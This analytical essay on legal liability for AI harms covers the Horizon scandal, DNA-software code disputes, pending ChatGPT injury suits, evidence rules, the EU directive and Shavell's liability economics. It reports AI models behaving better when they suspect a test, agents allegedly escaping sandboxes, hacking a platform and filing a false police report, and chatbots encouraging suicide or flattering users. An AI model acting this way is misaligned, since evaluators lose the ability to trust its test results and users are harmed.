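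A defendant could rebut the presumption by producing evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence. In 2010, a jury convicted Seema Misra of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey, and she went to prison while pregnant. Unlike most defendants, she had a computer expert, but he never received many of the records he asked for, and a Fujitsu engineer defended the system in court.

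Each jury also saw only one subpostmaster's case. It had to decide whether this person was a thief or a large organisation's software was wrong, and theft may well have seemed more likely. Convictions per year had risen more than sixfold, which should have made a software fault much more plausible, but the Post Office was far better placed than any jury to notice the rise.

Civil courts also accepted evidence from Horizon at first. In 2007, the Post Office won a claim for about £26,000 against Lee Castleton, who could not afford a lawyer. The judge found no fault with Horizon and ordered him to pay about £321,000 in costs, which bankrupted him.

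*Bates v Post Office* ended differently because 555 subpostmasters sued together and an outside investor paid for the case. Their lawyers obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted handing over, and their expert used it to trace faults in the software. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that staff could change a branch's data remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years. The Post Office also tried to have the judge, Peter Fraser, removed from the case. *Coulson persuaded not to speak out over Post Office slur* (Rose, 2026) revisits that attempt.

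In December 2019, Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its bugs had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024. The *Bates* claimants had settled for £57.75 million just before the ruling, but legal and funding costs left them only about £12 million, or roughly £20,000 each. The government later set up schemes to pay them more.

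People disagree about how far the presumption was to blame. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that apparently nobody ever quoted it in a subpostmaster's case. The presumption could still have influenced what lawyers asked for and what judges thought the defence had to prove. But defendants could have rebutted it if the Post Office had disclosed the error log.

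In the 1990s, some branches used an older accounting program called Capture. Section 69 still required proof that a computer was working properly, yet courts convicted subpostmasters on Capture's figures too. Those convictions are still in dispute. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that an influential group called them clearly unsafe in June 2026. If the group is right, restoring section 69 alone would not be enough to prevent unsafe convictions.

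In January 2025, the UK government asked for views on reform. Its *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) proposes that any new rule should cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. In February 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment that would require computer evidence to meet certain requirements before a criminal court could admit it. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) supports the amendment. The presumption was still in place in March, when Lord Beamish called it an "absurdity" and asked for reform in civil courts too, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records.

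Probable Futures, an academic research project, said in its response to the government that neither section 69 nor the presumption suits AI very well. Both rules concern whether the computer was working properly. An AI model that gives a wrong answer in 2% of cases may be working as its developer expects, so a court also needs to know how often it is wrong and in what circumstances.

### Disputes over source code

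American defendants have faced a similar problem with software that interprets DNA. Several people may leave DNA on the same object, and analysts often cannot tell by eye whose DNA is whose. Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix calculate how much more likely the mixture is if the suspect contributed to it than if he did not. In 2016 PCAST thought such programs a major improvement on human judgment, but it found good evidence for them only for some mixtures, such as those of three people in which each person supplied at least 20% of the DNA.

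Two programs can give different results for the same DNA sample. In a 2016 murder case in New York, TrueAllele's result on a sample from under the victim's fingernail was inconclusive, while STRmix's result strongly supported the claim that the suspect, Oral Hillary, had contributed to it. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not validated the program, and later acquitted Hillary.

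Defendants have therefore asked to see the source code, which the companies usually protect as a trade secret. Prosecutors reply that a program should be judged by whether it gives correct answers on samples with known contributors, and that reading the code is impractical. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines, and its developer estimated that a reviewer would need more than eight years to read them. In 2021, a New Jersey appeal court ordered disclosure of the code, on condition that the defence kept it confidential. New York's highest court accepted TrueAllele evidence in 2022 without requiring disclosure.

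Testing is the better way to measure a program's overall accuracy, but tests can miss a fault that appears only in unusual samples. For example, after a federal judge ordered New York City to disclose the code of its own DNA program in 2016, a defence expert found that the program sometimes dropped data from its calculations, which the published descriptions had not mentioned. The city said the effect was minor, a claim that nobody outside the laboratory could have checked without the code.

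### What carries over to AI

Civil claims about AI should avoid some of these problems. Lawyers will often take a strong case in return for a share of the damages, and claimants can pool their money as the subpostmasters did. Developers also replace their models quickly, so a mistaken ruling about one of them should matter for less time than *Marx* did. But later courts may cite a ruling that approved a developer's safety tests even after both the model and the tests have changed.

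The National Academy of Sciences found that judges also screen experts more strictly in civil cases than in criminal ones. But this may not help someone like Ruth Calder, because research the Academy cites suggests that judges are especially strict with claimants' experts. Courts have tended to admit weak evidence from prosecutors, who are usually the stronger party in criminal cases, and to exclude it from the weaker party in civil cases. Calder's computer scientist could therefore face a harder test than forensic examiners whose testimony contributed to death sentences.

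Access to the system is the closest parallel. Like the Post Office, an AI developer holds most of the evidence, and a claimant may not know what to ask for. In an English court, the developer could also rely on the presumption that its logs are accurate, since it applies in civil cases too.

Source code would help Calder less than it helps a defendant in a DNA case, because a model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers set during training, which no expert can read like a program. PCAST's approach would be more useful. It could not observe how human examiners reached their conclusions, so it asked for tests on many samples with known answers. Calder's expert could similarly test the agent on hundreds of altered prescriptions, but only if the developer had kept the version she used. American law requires companies to preserve evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but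 a developer may delete an old model before anyone connects it to an injury.

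## What must be proved when an AI system causes harm, and can courts judge it?

Even if the developer kept the right model, Ruth Calder still has to prove four things to win in negligence: that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused her bleed, and that the law compensates the kind of loss she suffered. In a product liability claim, she would have to prove a defect instead of duty and carelessness. People with real injuries are now litigating these points against AI companies, and most of their cases are at an early stage.

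### Duty

Duty is easy to prove in Calder's case because a developer clearly has to take care not to injure its own customers. It is harder to prove when a user hurts somebody else. A woman is suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

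American law does not usually hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime, and the main exceptions depend on a special relationship. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. Some people confide in chatbots as they would in a therapist, but a therapist has a few dozen patients, while a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, and most of those who write something violent don't intend to act on it. What a company could have known also depends on how closely it monitors conversations. If courts put too much weight on knowledge, a developer that scans for threats will be worse off than one that doesn't.

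Calder may also have trouble working out whom to sue. One company may have trained the model, another built the agent on top of it, and a third written the connection to the pharmacy. Each can say that the confirmation step was somebody else's job. In *Garcia*, the chatbot case, the judge let a claim go ahead against Google as the alleged supplier of a component, but the parties settled in January before anyone decided how much a supplier is liable for. Large companies can divide the cost among themselves by contract, but that doesn't help a claimant who finds out after the time limit has passed that she sued the wrong one.

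### Carelessness and defects

A negligence claim needs evidence of what a careful developer would have done. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that he was accused of embezzlement. In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because Walters had no such evidence. OpenAI's expert had testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so "industry practice" may mean little more than what the defendant and its closest rivals already do.

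The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, allege that OpenAI already had technology that blocks users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). A company that already uses a design elsewhere can hardly call it infeasible. But cutting off the conversation might also abandon a desperate teenager who had told nobody else. A jury would have to weigh the safety of one group of users against that of another, as with the steel frame in *Dawson v. Chrysler*.

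In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, the Raines' lawyers hedge by pleading both design defect and failure to warn under strict liability and under negligence. If the court decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the negligence claims may survive.

Four of the California cases against OpenAI also claim negligence per se, in which breaking a safety law counts as proof of carelessness. All four rely on the crime of deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Proving that the act was deliberate is difficult because a language model can produce words that encourage suicide without anyone at OpenAI intending it. A court would have to attribute intent to the software or find it in the people who designed it.

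A defect is also harder to define when a product behaves inconsistently. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce the right action one time and the wrong one the next. Since every such model fails sometimes, the court has to decide whether it fails too often, and rare failures take a lot of testing to find.

Suppose Calder's agent mishandles one dose change in 500. Her expert could rerun her request 200 times and have a 67% chance of seeing no error. The developer could rerun it 1,000 times and have about a 14% chance of seeing none. It takes about 1,500 runs without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 500, and about 30,000 to be equally confident that it is below 1 in 10,000. Even at 1 in 10,000, a million dose changes a year would lead to about 100 errors. Each rerun is also a valid test only if it reproduces the inbox,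 calendar and pharmacy account that the agent was working with.

### Safety tests as proof of care

The developer will probably offer its own safety tests as proof that it was careful. These are weaker evidence than a carmaker's crash tests, because a car behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. An advanced language model may notice signs that a situation is artificial and behave better than it would with real users.

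A model might behave perfectly whenever it suspects a test but misbehave in 10% of other cases. If it recognises 95% of tests, it will fail only 0.5% of them. If it suspects nothing in ordinary use, it will misbehave 10% of the time. Another model might recognise tests just as often and behave no differently, so a jury cannot tell from the pass rate alone whether a model behaves better when it suspects a test.

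Negligence depends on what the developer could reasonably have known, so a company that ran the best tests available may have been careful even if the results misled it. That argument weakens as it becomes better known that such tests can mislead. The reruns by Calder's expert may also look like tests to the agent and produce fewer errors than real users see. Records of ordinary use would be better evidence for either side, and the developer has them.

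### Causation

Random outputs make the "but for" test of causation easy to pass. An agent that fails once in 500 attempts would almost certainly have handled Calder's prescription correctly if it had tried again with nothing changed. So showing that a different design would probably have got it right proves very little. The court has to compare how often the two designs fail.

If a confirmation step would cut errors from 20 to 5 in every 10,000 prescriptions, it would prevent three-quarters of them, so it would probably have prevented Calder's. If better training would cut them only to 12, it would prevent 40%, and Calder would lose on that theory even though the developer's carelessness causes 8 errors in every 10,000 prescriptions. This is the doubling rule from the drug cases, and it produces the same odd results here.

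In one respect, claimants start with better evidence than Jean Bookout had against Toyota, because a chatbot usually keeps a word-for-word record of the conversation. OpenAI also relied on that record in its answer to the Raines. It said that ChatGPT had directed their son Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The record cannot establish what Adam would have done without ChatGPT.

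Two lawsuits against OpenAI show that the same conversations can raise separate questions of causation. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. His mother's estate is suing in state court, and his own estate is suing in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the state case, but he refused in April, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Courthouse News reports that he found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one. A jury could reasonably conclude that the chatbot contributed to the killing but not to the suicide, or the reverse.

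In a case closer to Calder's, a Florida pastor alleges that bad medical advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He will probably have to prove both that he would have seen a doctor sooner without the advice and that earlier treatment would have prevented the embolism. Courts handle medical questions like the second all the time.

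Experts who want to test such claims need the model as it was at the time. The coordinated California cases arise from OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *Case Update* by the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the claimants. OpenAI changed GPT-4o repeatedly. In April 2025, it released an update and withdrew it within days because the update flattered users too much, and in February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Now that it is being sued, OpenAI has to preserve the relevant versions. But an outside expert can run one only if OpenAI agrees or a judge orders it, and may have to do so on OpenAI's computers and under its conditions.

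Judges can order companies to disclose this material. In a copyright case brought by news publishers, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. The publishers included *The New York Times*, which could afford a long legal fight to get them.

### Damage

Purely emotional harm is seldom enough for a negligence claim, so some people whom AI has harmed may be unable to win damages. A death or a brain injury clearly counts, but several of the California claimants say that ChatGPT reinforced their delusions or worsened their mental state, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A claimant with a psychiatric diagnosis, hospital bills and lost wages will probably do better than one who was only frightened and isolated.

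Nobody can claim damages if there was no loss, however dangerous the conduct was. Four advocacy groups sought an injunction instead in November 2026, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over agents that had acted without human control. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI in July and hacked into another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not find out for days. It also alleges that an agent sent the Philadelphia police a false report.

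The groups were not victims of these incidents, and they want an injunction instead of damages. California's unfair competition law requires private claimants to have lost money or property. In 2023, the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting its own resources to counter the unlawful practice, so these groups may meet it too. If they do, a judge will have to decide what five companies must do to control their agents, without the guidance of a specific injury that a specific precaution would have prevented.

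### The lawsuits so far

Few judges have ruled on the main defences. In May 2025 Anne Conway, the federal judge in *Garcia*, treated Character Technologies' app as a product and declined, at that stage, to hold that its chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The company could have raised the First Amendment defence again later. It had not relied on Section 230, the immunity that Meta and Google invoke in the social media cases. That immunity is hard to apply to a chatbot that composes its own text. The settlement ended the case before an appeal, so no other court has to follow either ruling.

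The largest group of injury claims is in San Francisco. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Coordination lets claimants share experts and documents, which should help with the cost of testing a model. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that on October 14 lawyers filed four more claims, which they expect to join the group. None of the coordinated cases seems to have reached a jury.

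On the same day, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Their examples range from encouraging suicide to giving poor tax advice. The suits also mention agents that committed computer crimes, and Iowa's includes a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. That count is unusual because it concerns how a company develops its technology as well as what it sells.

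The states can avoid some of the proof problems that individuals face. Like New Mexico in its case against Meta, they can win on deception without proving that the product made a particular child ill. But even a complete victory would leave open whether the product makes children ill. The eight states share lawyers and much of the text of their complaints, but they filed in eight different courts, and the judges may reach different results, as judges did over Zantac.

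### What reaches federal judges

To find out which AI disputes courts deal with, Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, examined 559 written opinions by federal judges from 2006 to April 2026. They kept only cases in which AI was central to the dispute.

| Main topic | Opinions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI used in the legal process itself, such as AI-written filings | 217 | 39% |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24% |
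| Consumer protection | 86 | 15% |
| Data protection | 43 | 8% |
| Harmful conduct, including negligence | 38 | 7% |
| Discrimination and fairness | 22 | 4% |
| Competition | 18 | 3% |

Only 38 opinions were mainly about harmful conduct, and some of those did not involve injury. In one, a company complained that another had used its AI service without paying. Judges wrote more than five times as many opinions about lawyers and litigants using AI in court.

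The researchers then compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and failures. Failures and safety limitations of AI systems make up 26% of the incidents, and disinformation and surveillance make up another 8.5%, but neither category has a clear counterpart among the opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance across groups account for 15% of incidents but only 4% of opinions.

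One reason is that many claims end before a judge considers the harm. A claimant in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury of her own, so a near miss usually doesn't count. Terms of service often send disputes to arbitration, where a private decision-maker hears them and sets no precedent. Section 230 can also end a claim early. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), families said that Facebook's algorithm had recommended terrorist content. The Second Circuit held that Section 230 barred their claims and did not decide whether the algorithm had done any harm. Yu and Hutson describe these obstacles but do not count how many cases each one ended.

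The comparison is rough. An incident database depends on what people notice and report, so it doesn't record every harm either. The search also missed opinions that used a term such as "algorithm" instead of "artificial intelligence." GPT-5 classified most of the opinions, though it agreed closely with human reviewers on a sample of 50.

The biggest omission is state courts, which hear most American injury claims, including nearly all of the ChatGPT cases described above. The figures also leave out cases that settled without a written opinion. They are therefore decent evidence of which AI disputes federal judges write about, but poor evidence of how many injured people are suing.

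### Where jurors put the blame

When an AI injury case reaches a jury, the jurors may have to divide the blame between the people and companies involved. They cannot assign any of it to the AI system, which is not a legal person and has no money. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 199 Americans recruited online each read two of four short stories about harm involving AI: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a dangerous weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and the deletion of business files. Participants first divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI. They divided it again after learning that the AI could not be at fault.

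Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36%) blamed the AI at least once. The table shows how three participants who started from identical answers dealt with the leaked manuscript.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant B, afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
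| Participant C, afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. Participant B increased everyone's share in proportion, and Participant C blamed the company less than before. If the victim had lost $100,000 in a state that reduces damages by his share of the fault, he would recover $75,000 under Participant C's answer and $90,000 under Participant A's.

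How often this happens depends on how much of the AI's share the company should bear. If the company should bear all of it, as an employer does for an employee, some of that share moved to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). If the AI's share should instead be divided among everyone else in proportion to their existing shares, the victim or user received too much in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

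Nguyen and colleagues propose letting victims collect their full compensation from any careless company or user, a rule American law calls joint and several liability. This would protect a victim when blame is shifted to a user with no money. But jurors who know the rule might invent a little fault to make a rich company pay. The experiment tested several rules like this, where a small change in fault can greatly change the payment. When participants learned the rule, only 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold that triggered it, though some of the participants who crossed it gave new reasons that did not mention the money. The proposal would not help when blame is shifted to the victim alone, as happened in 23 of the 97 answers.

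Real juries may behave differently. The participants read a one-paragraph story and decided alone, without lawyers, experts or other jurors. In two of the four stories, the company by design played no part in causing the harm, so participants who refused to blame it may have been right. Everyone also saw the AI listed as a possible culprit at the start, which would not happen on a real verdict form, and there was no comparison group without that option. The experiment is good evidence that people disagree about who should answer for an AI system, but it can't show how much real victims would lose as a result.

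### When an AI supplies the evidence

AI may also provide some of the evidence about what went wrong. Calder's developer could have a second model read 50,000 of the agent's past conversations and report how often the agent mishandled a prescription. If a computer scientist testified about the result, the judge would screen it under Rule 702. But if an employee who had only run the second model submitted its output, Rule 702 would not clearly apply, and nobody could cross-examine the model.

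Proposed Rule 707, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules released for comment in August 2025, would close this gap by holding such output to the same standards as expert testimony. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* supports the rule as a way to stop parties from using AI to get around the safeguards for human experts. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) says the rule would instead encourage unreliable evidence.

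Critics also doubted that the problem existed. One witness in U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) had searched for cases in which somebody had tried this and found none as of January 2026. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that it was already happening, especially in criminal cases. Both accounts could be right, because a judge may admit such evidence without writing an opinion that a search would find.

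The committee's May 2026 redraft of the rule covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all "machine-generated" evidence and requires advance notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the draft note, judges should usually exclude output if nobody can explain how the system reached it, unless an expert can show how the system was trained and that its error rate is low. Parties offering output from large language models would often need that exception, since even the developers cannot fully explain a particular answer.

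Under the note, judges should also ask whether the opposing side and independent evaluators have had access to the system. This would be one of the most useful parts of the rule for someone like Calder, because a developer could no longer rely on a private model's analysis of its own logs without facing questions about who else had been able to check the analysis.

The committee then held back the redraft because it first wanted advice from technical experts. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) reports that the committee was also reviewing a survey of nearly 1,000 judges. Rule 707 is not among the proposals released for comment in August in U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026). The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule was needed at all, according to LCJ's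 *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*.

Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the project. It mentions the burden on litigators, the difficulty of defining AI and the slow pace of rulemaking. Even on the original timetable, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2027, according to Purdue Global Law School. That is more than two years and several generations of models after the committee first published it.

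### Europe makes proof easier

The European Union has addressed the same problems by changing what claimants must prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover all of it from any one of them.

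Courts in most of Europe have nothing like American discovery. Under the directive, once a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

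Another presumption seems especially suited to AI. If the technology is so complex that a claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving her case after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court will presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. In a European version of Calder's case, the untouched reminder might count as an obvious malfunction. The developer would then have to show that the agent was not defective, and it has the logs and the model to do so.

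The directive also covers products that change after they are sold. A company remains liable for defects that arise from its own updates, or from its failure to provide safety updates, as long as the product is under its control. Courts must consider whether a product can continue to learn. If a company substantially modifies an old product after the start date, the new rules can apply to it, but lawyers will probably argue about which changes to a model are substantial.

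National courts will have to decide what "excessive difficulty" and "likely" mean, and they may disagree. Easier proof will help more people with sound claims, but also make companies pay for some injuries that their products did not cause. Developers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although countries may remove that defence in some cases.

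The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of personal data files. That would include some of the injuries in the ChatGPT cases. It does not cover discrimination, purely financial loss, or damage to property used only for work.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled part of this gap by making it easier to prove fault and causation in ordinary negligence claims over AI, including claims against companies that use AI systems made by others. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI system therefore still has to rely mainly on national liability law and other EU rules, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

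## When does economic theory favour lawsuits, and when rules set in advance?

Rules that make harm easier to prove, like Europe's, matter even to people who never sue, because a developer that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. Economists have tried to work out when that incentive is enough and when the government also needs to set rules. The usual starting point is *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), which judges lawsuits and regulation by the same goal of minimising the combined cost of accidents and their prevention.

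In Shavell's account, the choice depends on four things, including who knows more about the risk. Whoever creates the risk usually knows more about it, which favours lawsuits because the threat of damages leaves that party to choose the precautions. But a regulator may know more about a hazard that takes expensive research to understand. *Smart Instrument Mixes to Deal with Legal but Unhealthy Products and Services* (Faure, Visscher and Weber, 2021) points out that a company has little reason to pay for such research if its competitors can copy the results.

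Economic theory also favours regulation when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do, because the company will ignore any harm beyond what it could pay for. The same is true when a company expects to escape a lawsuit because the harm is hard to trace, takes years to appear, or costs each victim too little to be worth suing over.

Finally, administrative cost generally favours lawsuits. Courts spend money only after an accident, whereas inspectors also have to check companies that would never have hurt anyone. Each lawsuit is expensive, though. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar victims receive.

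### The firm's calculation

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) puts much of this into symbols. A firm spends x on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident causes harm h. Society is best off when the firm chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) · h

which means spending more on care until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected harm. But victims sue only with probability q, and the firm has assets of only y. Under strict liability, where it owes damages even if it was careful, the firm will minimise

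x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. The two expressions are the same only if victims always sue and the firm can always pay. Otherwise the firm will usually spend too little.

Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million harm from 2% to 0.5%. It prevents $1.5 million of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But if the firm can pay only $50 million, the precaution cuts its expected liability by 1.5% of $50 million, or $0.75 million, so the firm skips it. If the firm can pay in full but victims sue only 60% of the time, the reduction is 60% of $1.5 million, or $0.9 million, and the firm still skips it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence that inability to pay leads firms to skip precautions, and it discusses compulsory insurance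 as a remedy.

Negligence, the kind of liability that most clearly applies to AI developers, is less sensitive to these problems. A careful firm owes nothing under negligence, so taking care removes the whole 2% risk of having to pay. The firm that victims sue 60% of the time now saves $1.2 million and takes the precaution. The firm with $50 million saves exactly what the precaution costs, $1 million, so it is indifferent. Only a firm with both problems clearly skips the precaution, because it would save just $0.6 million.

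But under strict liability, a court has to establish the harm and who caused it, while under negligence it must also work out how much care was worth taking. Shavell (2002) notes in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* that the technical information this requires can be especially hard for courts to obtain or evaluate.

Negligence also does not limit how much of a risky product a careful firm sells. In one of Shavell's examples, a product costs 12 to make carefully and causes another 3 of expected harm to strangers. Under negligence it sells for 12, so a customer who values it at 13 buys it, although it costs society 15. Under strict liability the price would be 15 and that customer would not buy it. Likewise, a developer that takes every reasonable precaution has no incentive under negligence to limit how many people use its model.

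### One rule for many firms

A regulator can make a firm take care even if the firm could not pay damages, but it often has to apply the same rule to firms that pose different risks.

Suppose an accident would cause $100 million of harm at each of ten firms and $20 million at each of ten others, and the regulator cannot tell which are which. The $1 million precaution prevents $1.5 million of expected harm at each dangerous firm but only $0.3 million at each safer one. Requiring it of all twenty would cost $20 million and prevent $18 million of expected harm. The regulator does better by requiring nothing, but then society misses the net gain of $5 million it would get if only the dangerous firms took the precaution.

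Lawsuits avoid this problem if each firm knows its own risk. Shavell's main result is that using both methods is generally best when lawsuits are a weakened but still serious threat. To see why, suppose there is also a cheaper precaution that costs $0.25 million and lowers the chance of an accident at every firm from 3.5% to 2%. It prevents at least $0.3 million of expected harm at each firm, so all twenty should take it. The table shows the harm avoided minus the cost of care. In this example, the rule requires only the cheaper precaution, and firms are strictly liable and can all pay.

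| | Victims always sue | Victims sue 80% of the time | Victims sue 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | $13m | $13m | $13m |
| Lawsuits alone | $18m | $17.5m | $12.5m |
| Both | $18m | $18m | $13m |

When victims sue 80% of the time, lawsuits lead the dangerous firms to take both precautions. The safer firms take neither, because the cheaper one saves each of them only $0.24 million, slightly less than it costs. Adding the rule, which requires only the cheaper precaution, makes the safer firms take it, while the dangerous firms still take both. When victims sue 60% of the time, the dangerous firms do no more than the rule requires, so adding lawsuits to the rule has no effect. When victims always sue, the rule has no effect because lawsuits alone already lead every firm to do at least what it requires.

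The best rule is often more lenient when lawsuits back it up. In Shavell's example, an accident could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm. The best rule on its own requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. If firms have assets of $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, the best rule requires only $70, because most firms will spend more than that anyway. If firms have $60,000 and victims sue half the time, the requirement goes back up to $86.12. This is a possible defence of the light AI rules that American states have passed, but only if developers have good reason to fear lawsuits.

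### The cost of checking

*A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) examines the administrative advantage of lawsuits more closely. In its example, a restaurant can spend $2,000 on sprinklers, which cut the chance of a fire that does $100,000 of harm from 4% to 1%. Checking whether a restaurant has sprinklers costs $500, so a regulator that inspects every restaurant spends that much on each. With a $100,000 fine for missing sprinklers, it could inspect a random 2% of restaurants and still make sprinklers worth buying, at an average cost of $10 per restaurant.

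Under negligence, a court checks a restaurant's conduct only after a fire. Once the restaurants have sprinklers, only 1% of them have fires, so checking costs an average of $5 per restaurant. A restaurant still has good reason to install sprinklers, because without them it would have a 4% chance of a fire and the court examination that follows.

This advantage depends partly on a court being able to check as cheaply as an inspector. If the court's examination cost $5,000, a negligence rule would cost $50 per restaurant, less than inspecting them all but more than inspecting at random. Software disputes can cost far more, as the 18 months Michael Barr's team spent on Toyota's code suggest. The example also assumes that restaurants can pay for the harm and that victims can prove what caused it. Shavell thinks regulation is still necessary because these assumptions often fail.

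### When courts make mistakes

In the first example, courts always know whether a firm was careful. Suppose instead that, after an accident, a court excuses a careless firm with probability b and blames a careful one with probability a. Under negligence, if victims always sue, the careless firm expects to pay 2% × (1 − b) × $100 million, and the careful firm expects to pay 0.5% × a × $100 million. Taking care is worthwhile for the firm only if the difference is more than the $1 million that care costs.

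If the court never makes a mistake, the difference is $2 million. Each percentage point of wrongful excuses reduces it by $20,000, and each point of wrongful blame reduces it by $5,000. Wrongful excuses matter four times as much here because careless firms have four times as many accidents. If both mistakes happen 40% of the time, the difference is $1 million and the firm has nothing to gain from taking care.

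Real error rates are hard to find, but David Studdert's study of malpractice claims suggests that defendants are wrongly excused roughly 27% of the time and wrongly blamed 28% of the time. With those rates, the difference is $1.32 million and the firm still takes care. It would also take care if victims sued only 60% of the time but there were no such errors. With both problems, the difference falls to about $0.79 million and the firm does not take care.

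Courts' mistakes can also make firms too careful. Shavell explains that a firm may take more care than is worthwhile if it fears a court will underestimate its care. Ruth Calder's developer, for example, might make its agent ask for confirmation of every trivial action, which would protect the company more than it would protect patients.

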